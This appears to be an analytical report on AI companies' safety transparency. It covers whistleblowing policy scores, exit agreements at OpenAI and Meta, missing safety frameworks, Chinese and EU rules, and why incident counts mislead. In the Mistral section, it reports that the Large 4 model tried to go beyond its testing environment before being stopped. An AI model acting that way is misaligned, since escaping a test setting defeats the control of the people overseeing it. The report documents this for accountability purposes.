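The total is the average of the five dimension scores. An AI-specific item counts twice as much as an item on reporting channels because the AI-specific dimension has half as many items.

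The Summer 2026 results use evidence up to June 3, 2026:

| Company | What outsiders can read | Survey answers on whistleblowing | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its safety framework | Yes | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | From the previous survey | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Full policy | Yes | 5.4 |
| Meta | Code of conduct and harassment policy | Yes | 4.7 |
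| xAI | Brief statement on reporting to authorities | From the previous survey | 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Code of ethics | None | 0.5 |
| Mistral | Brief statement that it has a policy | None | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | Nothing | None | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | Nothing | Skipped | 0.0 |

Google DeepMind scores slightly higher than OpenAI on whistleblowing, although OpenAI has published a full policy and Google DeepMind has no dedicated public one. Google DeepMind would rank far behind if the companies were judged only on what they publish. But its score depends heavily on survey answers that outsiders can't check against a published policy.

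Some of the printed scores also don't match the item scores. Google has 10 on all four AI-specific items but 9 for the dimension, the same dimension score as in the previous edition. With a 10, its total would be about 5.8, the highest of any company. Mistral's items average 0.1, but its printed score is 0.5. So differences of a few tenths are not worth interpreting.

### What a zero means

Anthropic's dimension scores, calculated from the items, are 8.25 for reporting channels, 7 for protection, 3 for investigation, 0 for governance and 10 for AI-specific provisions:

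(8.25 + 7 + 3 + 0 + 10) ÷ 5 = 5.65

The 0 for governance reflects a lack of information. Leaving that dimension out gives 28.25 ÷ 4, or about 7.1. The true governance score could be anywhere from 0 to 10, so the overall score could be from 5.65 to 7.65.

The same calculation for the four highest-scoring companies, using Google's printed 9 for AI-specific provisions, gives these results:

| Company | Missing information counted as 0 | Governance left out | Range if missing governance items are unknown |
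|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.65 | 7.06 | 5.65–7.65 |
| Google DeepMind | 5.65 | 7.06 | 5.65–7.65 |
| OpenAI | 5.38 | 6.73 | 5.38–7.38 |
| Meta | 4.74 | 5.42 | 4.74–6.34 |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have the same score to two decimal places, and the published gap between them comes from rounding. All four companies' ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the scores which one has the best policy. The true uncertainty is larger than these ranges suggest, because some zeros in the other dimensions may also reflect missing information.

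A zero may mean that the scorers read a company's published policy and didn't find the provision, or that the company, like DeepSeek, has published no policy for them to read.

In the governance dimension, all nine companies scored 0 for outcome measures, rules on keeping records, secure documentation and outside certification. It would be surprising if Google, a large public company, had no rules on how long to keep its investigation files. Many of these zeros probably reflect secrecy rather than missing safeguards.

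The institute still has a good reason to count missing information as zero. Suppose a company's policy would score 8 on one item and 2 on another. If the institute left missing items out of the average, the company could raise its score from 5 to 8 by refusing to answer the question about its weaker provision. Under the zero rule, refusing lowers its score to 4. The rule gives companies a reason to answer, but it also makes the scores poor estimates of unpublished policies. Printing the number of missing items beside each score would help readers without weakening that incentive.

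### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI was the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, but only after a scandal about what it had asked departing employees to sign. In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed severance papers that let OpenAI cancel equity former employees had already earned if they disparaged the company. The technology news site The Information describes this as an under-the-radar policy that required people to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their equity.

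OpenAI removed the clauses and said it had never taken back anyone's equity. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, though the Future of Life Institute notes that leaked paperwork later showed he had approved the wording. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit founded in Berlin, OpenAI also released former employees from their non-disparagement obligations, except where the agreement was mutual.

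In June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees, with people from other AI companies, published an open letter calling for a right to warn the public about AI risks. All the current employees who signed it stayed anonymous. In July, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements illegally stopped staff from alerting regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to prevent such reports. AIWI knows of no publicly disclosed outcome.

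OpenAI (2024) published its policy in October 2024. Transformer criticised the text as too general about protections and pointed out that reports went through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend OpenAI against them. AIWI also evaluated the policy and sent its findings to OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI replaced the policy with a 13-page version in January 2026, but told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the assessment.

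At least one important provision of OpenAI's policy changed. In the 2025 survey, the company said the policy set no deadlines for responding to reports. In the 2026 survey, it said it acknowledges reports within seven days and provides updates within 30. Its scores on the two items about deadlines rose from 0 to 10.

Before the leak, outsiders couldn't have learned about the exit terms from OpenAI's public documents. A whistleblowing policy might not have revealed them either, because a company can put restrictions on speech in a separate contract. Anyone assessing a company's whistleblower protections also needs to know what it asks people to sign when they leave.

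### The campaign for publication

In July 2025, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025) launched a campaign asking AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Its campaign page, AIWI's *AI Companies*, uses three levels of transparency:

- **Level 0:** The company says it has a policy, gives contact details or makes a general promise not to retaliate.
- **Level 1:** The full policy is public, including who it protects, how investigations work and what rights people have to report externally.
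- **Level 2:** The company also publishes evidence of how the system works in practice, such as retaliation complaints, surveys of employees' trust and the results of outside audits.

The six companies AIWI initially assessed (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral) all met Level 0. Only OpenAI met Level 1, and none met Level 2. AIWI says it rates only transparency, not the quality of the policy, the company's culture or its past treatment of whistleblowers. A company could therefore reach Level 1 with a poor policy, or Level 2 by publishing figures that show widespread retaliation.

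AIWI argues that whistleblowing policies contain procedures and legal guarantees, not trade secrets. Companies as varied as Heineken and the chip-equipment maker ASML publish theirs. AIWI also cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

An evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems in the Netherlands put Google in the bottom three, according to AIWI, yet Google ranks near the top of the *AI Safety Index*. The two evaluations use different criteria, and the index ranks Google against only eight AI companies, several of which disclosed almost nothing. A high rank there doesn't mean that Google's whistleblowing system is good by the standards of large companies generally.

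AIWI also interviewed current and former employees of leading AI companies and found that many didn't know about or understand their employers' whistleblowing systems. One former insider said that managers were automatically told when someone took whistleblowing training. People who agree to speak to a whistleblowing organisation may be more distrustful than their colleagues, so the interviews can't establish how common the problem is, but they do reveal a weakness that scoring a policy's text would miss.

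AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one company had sent a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign, even though AIWI had offered to help the company before and after the launch. Koch wouldn't name the company because AIWI was still trying to work with it. Without the name or the letter, outsiders can't count the incident against any particular developer or judge the company's legal objections.

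### The reasons companies give for secrecy

The companies' explanations have been brief. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), xAI's explanation for keeping its policy private was "Only applies to xAI employees". In the next survey, xAI gave no reason. Meta told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that its full policy is available to its personnel and that its public code of conduct summarises the policy.

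In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, Google DeepMind chose the option for companies with a public whistleblowing policy and linked to Google's code of conduct, adding that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing. The institute still classifies the company as having no public policy. The code does describe reporting channels and promises no retaliation, but readers can't see the internal rules that would apply to a particular complaint.

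None of this shows that companies would be harmed by publishing their whistleblowing policies. Outsiders have an interest even in a policy that covers only employees, because employees may be the only people who know about a danger. A summary may be enough to find a phone number, but not to learn who investigates a complaint about a senior executive.

The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections on the grounds that these laws could expose trade secrets. That argument concerns what employees may disclose, and it doesn't explain why companies' whistleblowing policies should be secret. But Anthropic publicly supported SB 53, which includes such protections, so its position has varied with the bill.

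### What changed when Anthropic published

In the 2025 survey, Anthropic answered "Non-public policy exists", referred readers to its transparency website and said it expected to publish more soon. The website, which includes Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, described some of the company's reporting channels. In December 2025, Anthropic published a policy on how staff can report suspected breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

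The main limitation of Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy is that it is only partial, as the title of AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) indicates. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it still has a broader internal policy on violations of law, company policies and its own standards. Outsiders can now read the rules for reporting a suspected failure to run a required safety test, but not the rules for reporting suspected fraud.

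Koch welcomed the fact that Anthropic had published its whistleblowing policy without a scandal or direct pressure from regulators. But Anthropic was under some indirect pressure. SB 53 would soon require an anonymous reporting channel, and the EU's Code of Practice lists publishing a whistleblowing policy online as an example of healthy risk culture.

Anthropic's quality score had already risen sharply before it published the policy. In this table, a dagger marks scores for which the institute had the company's own survey answers on whistleblowing, including answers carried over from an earlier edition:

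| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.4 | 4.7† | 5.7† |
| OpenAI | 3.6† | 4.8† | 5.4† |
| Google DeepMind | 1.5 | 4.9† | 5.6† |
| Meta | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.7† |
| xAI | 2.3† | 1.0† | 1.0† |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each gained more than two points in the edition for which they first answered the questions, although none had published a full policy in the meantime. But xAI's score fell after it answered by describing a policy that covered only violations of the law and named no specific forms of prohibited retaliation.

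Changes in the scoring account for some of the gains. OpenAI had the same public policy in both 2025 editions and answered the survey both times, yet its score rose by 1.2 points. Google told the institute in 2026 that nothing had changed since its previous answers, but its score rose from 4.9 to 5.6. On individual items, Google's score rose from 0 to 8 for protecting investigators and fell from 10 to 0 for anonymous two-way reporting.

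Anthropic's gain of about 0.9 points after publication could therefore partly reflect different scoring. About 0.25 points of the gain came from a single item, which rose from 0 to 10: whether the people covered by the policy can easily find it. That item is close to a measure of transparency, so the institute's two scores partly overlap.

The scores don't suggest that Anthropic had been hiding an unusually weak policy. But it may have improved the text before publishing it, and outsiders can't compare the published version with the one it had when it answered the 2025 survey.

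### How far to trust the survey

The survey's main advantage is that it covers policies outsiders can't read. The institute also publishes the answers, so an employee who knows an answer is false can contradict it. This makes a published answer better evidence than a private assurance.

But the institute can't verify the answers, and companies have an interest in giving flattering ones. In 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all chose the strongest option available, saying that their investigators could open cases involving senior management and hire outside experts without approval. xAI's overall quality score was only 1.0, so the question did little to distinguish good systems from bad ones.

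Anthropic's case suggests that checking survey answers against published policies can matter. In 2025, Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it fully protected employees who went to outsiders such as regulators or journalists when internal channels failed. In the Winter 2025 edition, the institute gave it a score of 10 for protecting public disclosure. The institute lowered that score to 0 in the next edition, after Anthropic had published its policy.

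The scorers probably looked for this protection in the text and didn't find it. Google DeepMind gave the same survey answer in 2025 and still has its 10, although it hasn't published a dedicated policy that would let outsiders check the answer. If that explanation is right, Anthropic lost almost 0.3 points from its total because outsiders could check its claim.

OpenAI also claimed full protection for external disclosures, but its note referred only to government agencies that enforce laws. An employee who relied on the multiple-choice answer and went to a journalist might have less protection than expected. OpenAI's score for public disclosure fell from 10 to 5 between the same two editions.

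The institute doesn't always accept the strongest answer. Google said in 2025 that it acknowledged reports within seven days and reached an outcome within 90, but it received 0 for acknowledgement and 2 for timely feedback in both that edition and the next. To understand a score, readers therefore have to look up both the survey answer and the item.

Companies can also skip questions. Z.ai declined to answer the whistleblowing section in 2025 and reported no changes in 2026, which left the institute with nothing to score. Anthropic left the 2025 question about investigators' technical expertise blank and received 0 for the corresponding item. Its score rose to 10 in the next edition, which is better evidence of a change in what the institute knew than of Anthropic hiring better investigators.

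### Meta's policy and Meta's conduct

A good score for policy quality may be weak evidence of how a company treats its staff, as Meta's case shows. Its policy received 10 for confidentiality, for prohibiting retaliation and for protecting people who report in good faith. Its AI-specific score rose from 0 to 8 after it answered the survey, although Meta described its protocols for reporting AI risks as still under development. The recipients of those reports would include the Chief AI Officer, who may be responsible for the work being reported.

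Meta's treatment of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, is much less reassuring. She published a memoir in 2025 and, before the US Senate, accused the company of cooperating with China's government and misleading lawmakers. Meta invoked a non-disparagement clause in her 2017 severance agreement and won an emergency arbitration order that bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company. She faces a $50,000 fine for each breach.

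Meta says in its defence that Wynn-Williams signed the agreement voluntarily and that the order doesn't prevent her from speaking to Congress. Meta used similar separation agreements in its 2022 mass layoffs, and in 2024 a judge at the National Labor Relations Board, the American labour regulator, ruled that they were illegal. Meta had offered more than 7,000 people extra severance pay in exchange for accepting confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses that the judge considered "unlawfully overbroad".

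In the quality test, Meta scored 0 on whether its policy prevents such agreements from blocking safety reports, but a perfect 10 on that item would have raised its average only from 4.7 to 5.0. That item matters much more to someone deciding whether to speak publicly after leaving Meta than its weight in the average reflects.

The Wynn-Williams case is good evidence that Meta will enforce a non-disparagement agreement, but weaker evidence of how it would treat an AI researcher who used its internal channel. Wynn-Williams didn't work on AI, and the dispute concerns a public memoir rather than an internal report about a dangerous model. Meta also hasn't taken every whistleblower to court. Frances Haugen gave thousands of internal files to regulators and Congress in 2021, and the Future of Life Institute records no litigation between her and the company.

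Records of such disputes also include unfounded claims. A Google sales employee in Britain alleged that the company had retaliated against her for whistleblowing, but an employment judge dismissed all her claims. Counting accusations would make Google look worse without showing that it had broken its own rules.

A lack of reported incidents is also hard to interpret. The institute found no public reports of retaliation or disputes over non-disparagement agreements at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. These companies are younger and much smaller than Meta, so fewer people have had the chance to complain. Complaints are also less likely to reach the press when former employees obey non-disparagement agreements.

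## Companies with no published safety framework

When a company has no public safety framework, outsiders can't grade its rules or compare them with its conduct. They can still look at what else the company has disclosed and whether it ever promised to publish a framework.

Stelling and colleagues name six developers that promised a framework under the Seoul commitments but hadn't published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. They also list Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework. There is no sign that any of the eight has published one since. The Future of Life Institute, which reviewed evidence up to June 3, 2026, found none from Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. The information on the other four is a few months older.

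### Who kept the Seoul promise

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the sixteen organisations that initially promised to publish a safety framework. They had until the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, to do so. Four more companies made the same promise later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

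| Signatories | Published a framework | Published something else | Published neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Chinese companies | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 17 others | 12 | 2 | 3 |

IBM and Samsung are the two companies in the middle column. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of frameworks, notes that IBM summarised its existing governance practices and that Samsung published a framework for AI on its devices.

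None of the three Chinese signatories has published a framework, so the lack of one at Z.ai doesn't help outsiders distinguish it from its Chinese peers. Three companies are a tiny sample, but the pattern fits the earlier point that such documents are less customary in China. Mistral's lack of a published framework is stronger evidence of weak practice, because only two other signatories outside China haven't published one.

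Breaking a promise to publish is also evidence about a company's reliability, whatever the company does internally. The Seoul promise was easy to keep, since Cohere kept it with a framework that SaferAI scored at 8%. Mistral and Z.ai could have published something equally thin, and they knew from signing that a framework was expected. If either makes another voluntary promise with no penalty for breaking it, outsiders should give it less weight than the same promise from Cohere. A signatory that has stopped building frontier models might reasonably think the promise no longer applies, but it could easily say so.

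Publishing a framework late is a smaller failing than never publishing one. In March 2025, METR still listed Nvidia among the companies without a framework, but Nvidia has since published one. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged that most of the original sixteen companies had fallen short of some part of the promise, including Meta, xAI and Mistral. Meta and xAI now have full frameworks.

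Alibaba and DeepSeek broke no such promise. The absence of a framework shows a lack of transparency at both companies, but it doesn't show that they go back on their word. (They may have made other pledges, because the Future of Life Institute says its reviewers gave all four silent companies a little credit for signing "relevant safety commitments".)

If outsiders penalize companies for breaking promises but not for refusing to make them, cautious companies will learn to promise nothing. But the signatories gained good publicity at Seoul, and if outsiders don't hold them to their word, they get that benefit without having to keep their promises. It is sensible to mark all four companies down equally for transparency, and Mistral and Z.ai also for reliability.

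### What the four companies have shown

The Future of Life Institute checked one recent model from each company for published tests of dangerous capabilities.

| | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed at Seoul | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Answered the 2026 survey | Yes | No | No | No |
| Model checked | GLM-5 | Qwen 3.5 Max | V4 | Large 3 |
| Tests for help with biological or chemical weapons | No details | None found | None found | None found |
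| Tests for help with cyberattacks | A capability score only | None found | None found | None found |
| Grade for risk assessment | F | F | F | F |

All five companies in the index with a published framework also report tests in both areas. None of the four without one does so in a way the institute could credit. Those four could have run tests without reporting them, since a company that keeps its framework private may keep its test results private for the same reason.

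Z.ai's one entry in the cyber row is GLM-5's score of 43.2% on CyberGym, which measures whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. Z.ai presented the score as a measure of the model's capability, and the institute didn't count it as risk assessment. The same score could have been safety evidence if Z.ai had published a framework stating in advance what score would concern it and what it would do in response.

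Each company's silence has at least three possible explanations: the company may do little safety work, do the work but keep it private, or show it only to an authority. Readers can't judge how much the third explains without knowing what the authorities ask for.

### What Chinese regulators ask to see

China requires AI companies to file their algorithms with the state and assess the security of a service before launching it. Companies must also label AI-generated content, keep records of where their training data came from and make their models refuse certain requests. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, penalties include fines of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of turnover, suspension of the service and loss of the company's licence. Some offences can lead to prison.

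China's technical standards are formally voluntary, but one of them sets out how to carry out the security assessment that the binding rules require, so regulators use it to judge compliance. A Chinese developer can therefore do a great deal of safety work that it documents for officials but never publishes on its website.

However, the institute found no binding national rule or standard that explicitly addresses frontier risks, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping human control. The nearest texts are weaker:

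- A draft standard from Shanghai lists biological weapons, deception and self-replication among the dangers of large models, but the part on testing dangerous capabilities covers only cyberattacks.
- Shenzhen requires assessments of high-risk applications without saying which risks to assess. Its rules don't apply to Z.ai in Beijing, or to DeepSeek and Alibaba in Zhejiang.
- The national AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 calls for regular tests for loss of control, but it is only guidance.

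A Chinese regulator might therefore have extensive information on whether a chatbot refuses illegal requests but none on whether it could help someone culture a virus. Officials may informally ask for more, and companies often follow draft rules before they are final to stay on good terms with regulators. Even so, disclosure to the state does not explain the missing tests of catastrophic risk well, although it is a good explanation for unpublished work on content and data security.

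### Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek

There is fairly good evidence that Z.ai does safety work it doesn't publish. The institute records that Z.ai released the same version of GLM-5 that had gone through its final round of safety evaluations, which implies that the company ran some, although the institute found no details of them. Reviewers also credited Z.ai with safety research built into its products. Much of this evidence depends on the company's own account. On extreme risks, Z.ai defers to government guidance, an approach the index describes as "complete passivity". That guidance contains few firm requirements, so Z.ai probably works on the risks that Chinese law covers, and there is little evidence that it does much about the others.

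Alibaba didn't answer the survey, so more of what outsiders know about it comes from its models and technical publications. The reviewers found its safety benchmark results stronger than expected and thought it more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. It has a safety team for its Qwen models and a separate company-wide security team. A company that did no safety work would be unlikely to produce this record. Alibaba also seems willing to publish some unflattering facts, so general secrecy doesn't fully explain why it hasn't published a framework. Perhaps it has never written one, because no law it considers important requires it to.

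There is much less evidence about DeepSeek. It didn't answer the survey, the institute found no dangerous-capability tests for V4, and DeepSeek's models did badly on safety benchmarks. The benchmark results don't depend on what DeepSeek discloses, and like its silence, they suggest weak safety practices. DeepSeek probably has some safety practices, because it is subject to the same filing and assessment rules as other Chinese developers. But of the three Chinese companies, it gives outsiders the least reason to assume that it does careful work in private.

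One partial excuse is that DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose its companies in April 2026, before V4 came out. A developer that is some way behind might think its models aren't yet dangerous enough to need such tests. But that excuse holds only for a short time, because Bengio and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that models with downloadable weights, such as DeepSeek's, were less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

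### Mistral and the EU's AI Office

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice send their safety frameworks to the AI Office, so Mistral may have one that the public never sees. Siméon Campos of SaferAI explains in a talk on *The EU Code of Practice* that companies must also give the Office a model report by the time they release a model. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), signatories need to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so a company that decides it isn't necessary can comply without publishing anything.

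The Code would explain a company's silence better than the Chinese filings do, because it covers the right subjects. By default, signatories have to manage four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Mistral has signed the Code, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and told the French news agency AFP that it complies with the AI Act (*Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*).

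Mistral may not have sent the AI Office a framework. The Code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* explains. Mistral AI's legal page *Mistral Large 3.0* classifies that model only as a "General Purpose AI Model". If that label is complete, Mistral could fully comply with the law without writing a framework for Large 3.

The AI Act presumes systemic risk if training a model took more than 10^25 computing operations, and Mistral's newest model, Mistral Large 4, could be on either side of that line. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reports that the model, unveiled in October 2026, has a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active at a time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so Large 4 would reach the line after about 34 trillion tokens.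 Several developers have trained models on roughly that many tokens.

The AI Office has also only recently gained the power to check compliance. The Commission could not request information or recall models until August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Before then, a company that was late with its documents faced little risk of enforcement.

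Large 4 is the best evidence that Mistral does some safety work. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* reports that the company planned to give cybersecurity experts and government authorities a version with fewer restrictions before the public release. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, said the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment and the company had stopped it. Mistral held back the weights until the security tests were complete, although customers could already use a preview through its servers. In August, Mistral had also released Shieldstral, a small model that detects unsafe content.

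All of this came after the index stopped collecting evidence, so Mistral's grade of F doesn't reflect it. But the new material still leaves out what a framework would contain. Mistral reported that Large 4 solved 93% of the exercises in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and presented this as an advantage for people who defend software. The score also measures how much the model could help an attacker. Outsiders don't know what result would have made Mistral delay or cancel the release. In CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*, the company says the testing with governments and corporate users helped improve the model's performance, but mentions no standard that the model had to meet.

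Mistral objects to the index partly on the grounds that businesses that download its open-weight models can build the controls they need. But DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai also release open weights, and all three scored higher. Open release also makes the decision to release a model more important, because the company can't withdraw it afterwards. Goodtech's *Mistral Large 4* reports a 96.6% refusal rate for cyberattacks, but people who download a model can retrain it. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to undo techniques meant to make models resist harmful modification. Stock himself said that once the model is out, "it's impossible to contain access". Companies that release open weights therefore have more reason than most to explain how they decide to release a model.

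Mistral probably tests its models case by case, and either has no general plan or keeps it private. It may have given a plan to the AI Office, but if so, it could say that without revealing the contents. "We comply" could be true whether or not such a document exists. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told AFP that the institute had contacted Mistral many times about its survey, so the company had an easy opportunity to explain.

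### How the index allows for different laws

The Future of Life Institute admits that American and Chinese companies are hard to compare fairly. It says it isn't obvious whether companies are more likely to follow their own voluntary commitments, which are common in the United States, or draft laws and government standards not yet in force, which are common in China. It therefore gives reviewers a summary of Chinese law for each domain and lets them draw their own conclusions. It also lists the relevant parts of the EU Code and the three American state laws, and invites every company to supply unpublished information through the survey.

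The reviewers still graded every company on the same absolute scale, and they gave all three Chinese companies an F for risk assessment. Z.ai and Alibaba received slightly higher grades for safety frameworks because they have dedicated safety teams. One reviewer dismissed the commitments signed by the companies without a published framework as "generic and used only as a reference". The index attributes all three companies' ratings largely to China's regulatory environment rather than to their own leadership on safety.

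The legal summaries seem to have prevented the crudest mistake of assuming that a Chinese company without a framework operates without any rules. Reviewers can use a description of Chinese law to understand why a test report is missing, but not to learn what the test would have found. Companies outside China also received low grades. xAI failed overall despite having a framework, and Mistral came last.

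### Whether silence should score zero

The argument against giving these companies a zero is that it treats the American way of showing safety as the only one. A Chinese developer that files an accurate security assessment, and could lose its licence over a false one, may have given stronger assurance than a company that publishes a voluntary document whose commitments are mostly worded with "may". California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small compared with losing a licence. The Chinese company's safety work could be better than its grade, and publishing an American-style framework might bring it no benefit at home.

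However, some of the people at risk live outside the jurisdiction of the regulator that receives a company's safety assessment. Mistral began offering Z.ai's GLM 5.3 to its own customers in August 2026, so a European business can now use a Chinese model through a French company, and neither developer has published a safety framework. If the model helped someone attack a hospital in Brazil, knowing that officials in Beijing had seen an assessment would not reassure the patients. The same objection applies to a framework held by the AI Office in Brussels and to the confidential risk summaries that American developers send to California.

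Zero is a fair score for what the public can see, wherever the company is based. But it almost certainly underestimates what Z.ai and Alibaba do about safety, and probably what Mistral has done since Large 4. An index that combines disclosure and practice in one grade will be unfair to some companies.

When a rating leaves out companies with no published framework, readers could easily mistake its results for a description of the whole industry. SaferAI scored only the twelve published frameworks, and their median was 18%. If it had scored the six companies that broke the Seoul promise at zero, the median would have been 13.5%.

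A company that has shown its safety work only to a regulator could answer much of the criticism by publishing the date of each filing, the authority that received it, the risks it covered and whether anyone outside the company had checked the tests. This would take very little effort and would not help a thief or a rival, and outsiders would at least know which tests existed.

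## What incident reports reveal about safety

Incidents show how a company's safeguards perform in practice, whether or not it has published any rules about them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents as events that did or could have caused harm to people, property or the environment, so near misses count too. Outsiders can count only the incidents that are reported, so the company with the fewest reports is not necessarily the one with the fewest incidents or the one most worth trusting.

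Before the public hears about an incident from the company responsible, the company has to notice it and then decide to disclose it. The number of reports to expect is therefore:

reports = incidents × chance of detection × chance of disclosure

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in a year | 20 | 60 |
| Chance that the company detects an incident | 90% | 30% |
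| Chance that it discloses one it has detected | 80% | 20% |
| Expected reports | About 14 | About 4 |

If a careless company has three times as many incidents as a careful one but publishes a quarter as many reports, anyone who ranks the two by their number of reports will wrongly conclude that the careless company is safer.

It's hard to infer the number of incidents from the number of reports. In the example, the careful company reports 72% of its incidents and the careless one 6%. If an outsider knows only that a company is somewhere in that range, four reports could mean about 6 incidents or about 67. Changes over time are also hard to interpret. A company that improves its monitoring and raises its chance of detecting an incident from 30% to 90% will triple its reports even if it has no more incidents than before.

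The number of incidents also depends on how many people use a model. A model with 500 million users will probably be involved in more incidents than one with 5 million, even if each conversation with it is safer.

Totals for the whole industry have the same problem. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. But the database relies on media reports and probably misses many incidents, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* points out. More use of AI, or more interest from journalists, could have caused the rise even if no product became more dangerous.

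### Estimating what went unreported

Outsiders can sometimes estimate how much a company leaves out by looking at incidents that other people uncovered. Suppose a company has disclosed 14 incidents, and journalists, customers and victims independently find 10, of which the company had already disclosed 7. The company seems to disclose about 70% of its incidents, which suggests a total of about 20. If it had disclosed only one of the 10, the estimated total would be about 140.

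Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from the share of marked fish in a second catch. For incidents, it works only if outsiders are equally likely to find the ones a company disclosed and the ones it didn't. Outsiders mostly find dramatic incidents, which a company may disclose because it expects them to become public anyway. If so, the method overestimates the share of its incidents that the company disclosed.

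Hospitals are easier to check because patients' case notes provide a second record. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) cites a comparison of incident reports with case notes, which found that England's national reporting system captured only 5% of the errors that harmed patients. It also cites an American inspector general's finding that hospital reporting systems captured 14% of adverse events among Medicare patients. If a hospital that reports 5% of its harmful errors starts reporting 10%, its figures will double even though its care hasn't changed.

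An AI company's equivalent of case notes would be its logs of what its models did, which outsiders seldom see.

### Drug errors on hospital wards

Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises a 1996 study in which Amy Edmondson came across the reporting problem by accident. She expected hospital teams with better leadership and working relationships to make fewer drug errors, but their recorded error rates were higher.

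Edmondson studied eight randomly selected units in two teaching hospitals. Over six months, trained medical investigators looked for drug errors by reviewing charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports from staff. The units' error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. Separately, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about their units.

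Units whose staff rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly had higher error rates, with a correlation of 0.74. Ratings of the unit's performance and relationships had almost the same correlation with error rates. The correlation became slightly stronger when Edmondson adjusted for how ill patients were, so sicker patients don't explain it.

Edmondson concluded that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report their mistakes. A second researcher, who hadn't seen the error rates or the survey, observed the eight units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, apart from one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

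The most useful evidence comes from comparing errors by how the investigators found them. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only because staff volunteered them, and 0.31 (not statistically significant) for errors that also showed up in the charts. We'd expect this if good managers affect reporting much more than they affect mistakes. With only eight units, though, the difference could easily be chance.

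The study shows that a low error count may come from a team whose members are afraid to report, and that such a team will find it hard to learn from its errors. Edmondson acknowledged that she couldn't separate actual errors from detected ones, and that her data couldn't directly support the claim that open teams make fewer mistakes.

### Do hospitals that report more have fewer deaths?

Later studies compared whole hospitals. *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data* (Hutchinson, Young and colleagues, 2009) used reports from all acute hospitals in England. Hospitals that reported more incidents scored better on safety culture in a national staff survey and had better risk-management ratings from the body that handles negligence claims against the health service. But their reporting rates had no apparent relationship with death rates adjusted for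 the kinds of patients they treated.

Hutchinson and colleagues also found that slips, trips and falls made up a smaller share of the reports from hospitals that reported more. A patient's fall is easier to notice than a wrong dose, so a hospital that reports mostly falls may be missing its less visible errors. The same could be true of an AI company that reports only service outages and failures its users have already posted online. Readers can therefore learn from the kinds of incident a company reports as well as from the number.

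The National Patient Safety Agency, which collected the hospital reports, said that organisations with high and consistent reporting were more likely to show other signs of a strong safety culture (NPSA, 2009). It also began publishing a summary of each organisation's reports that year.

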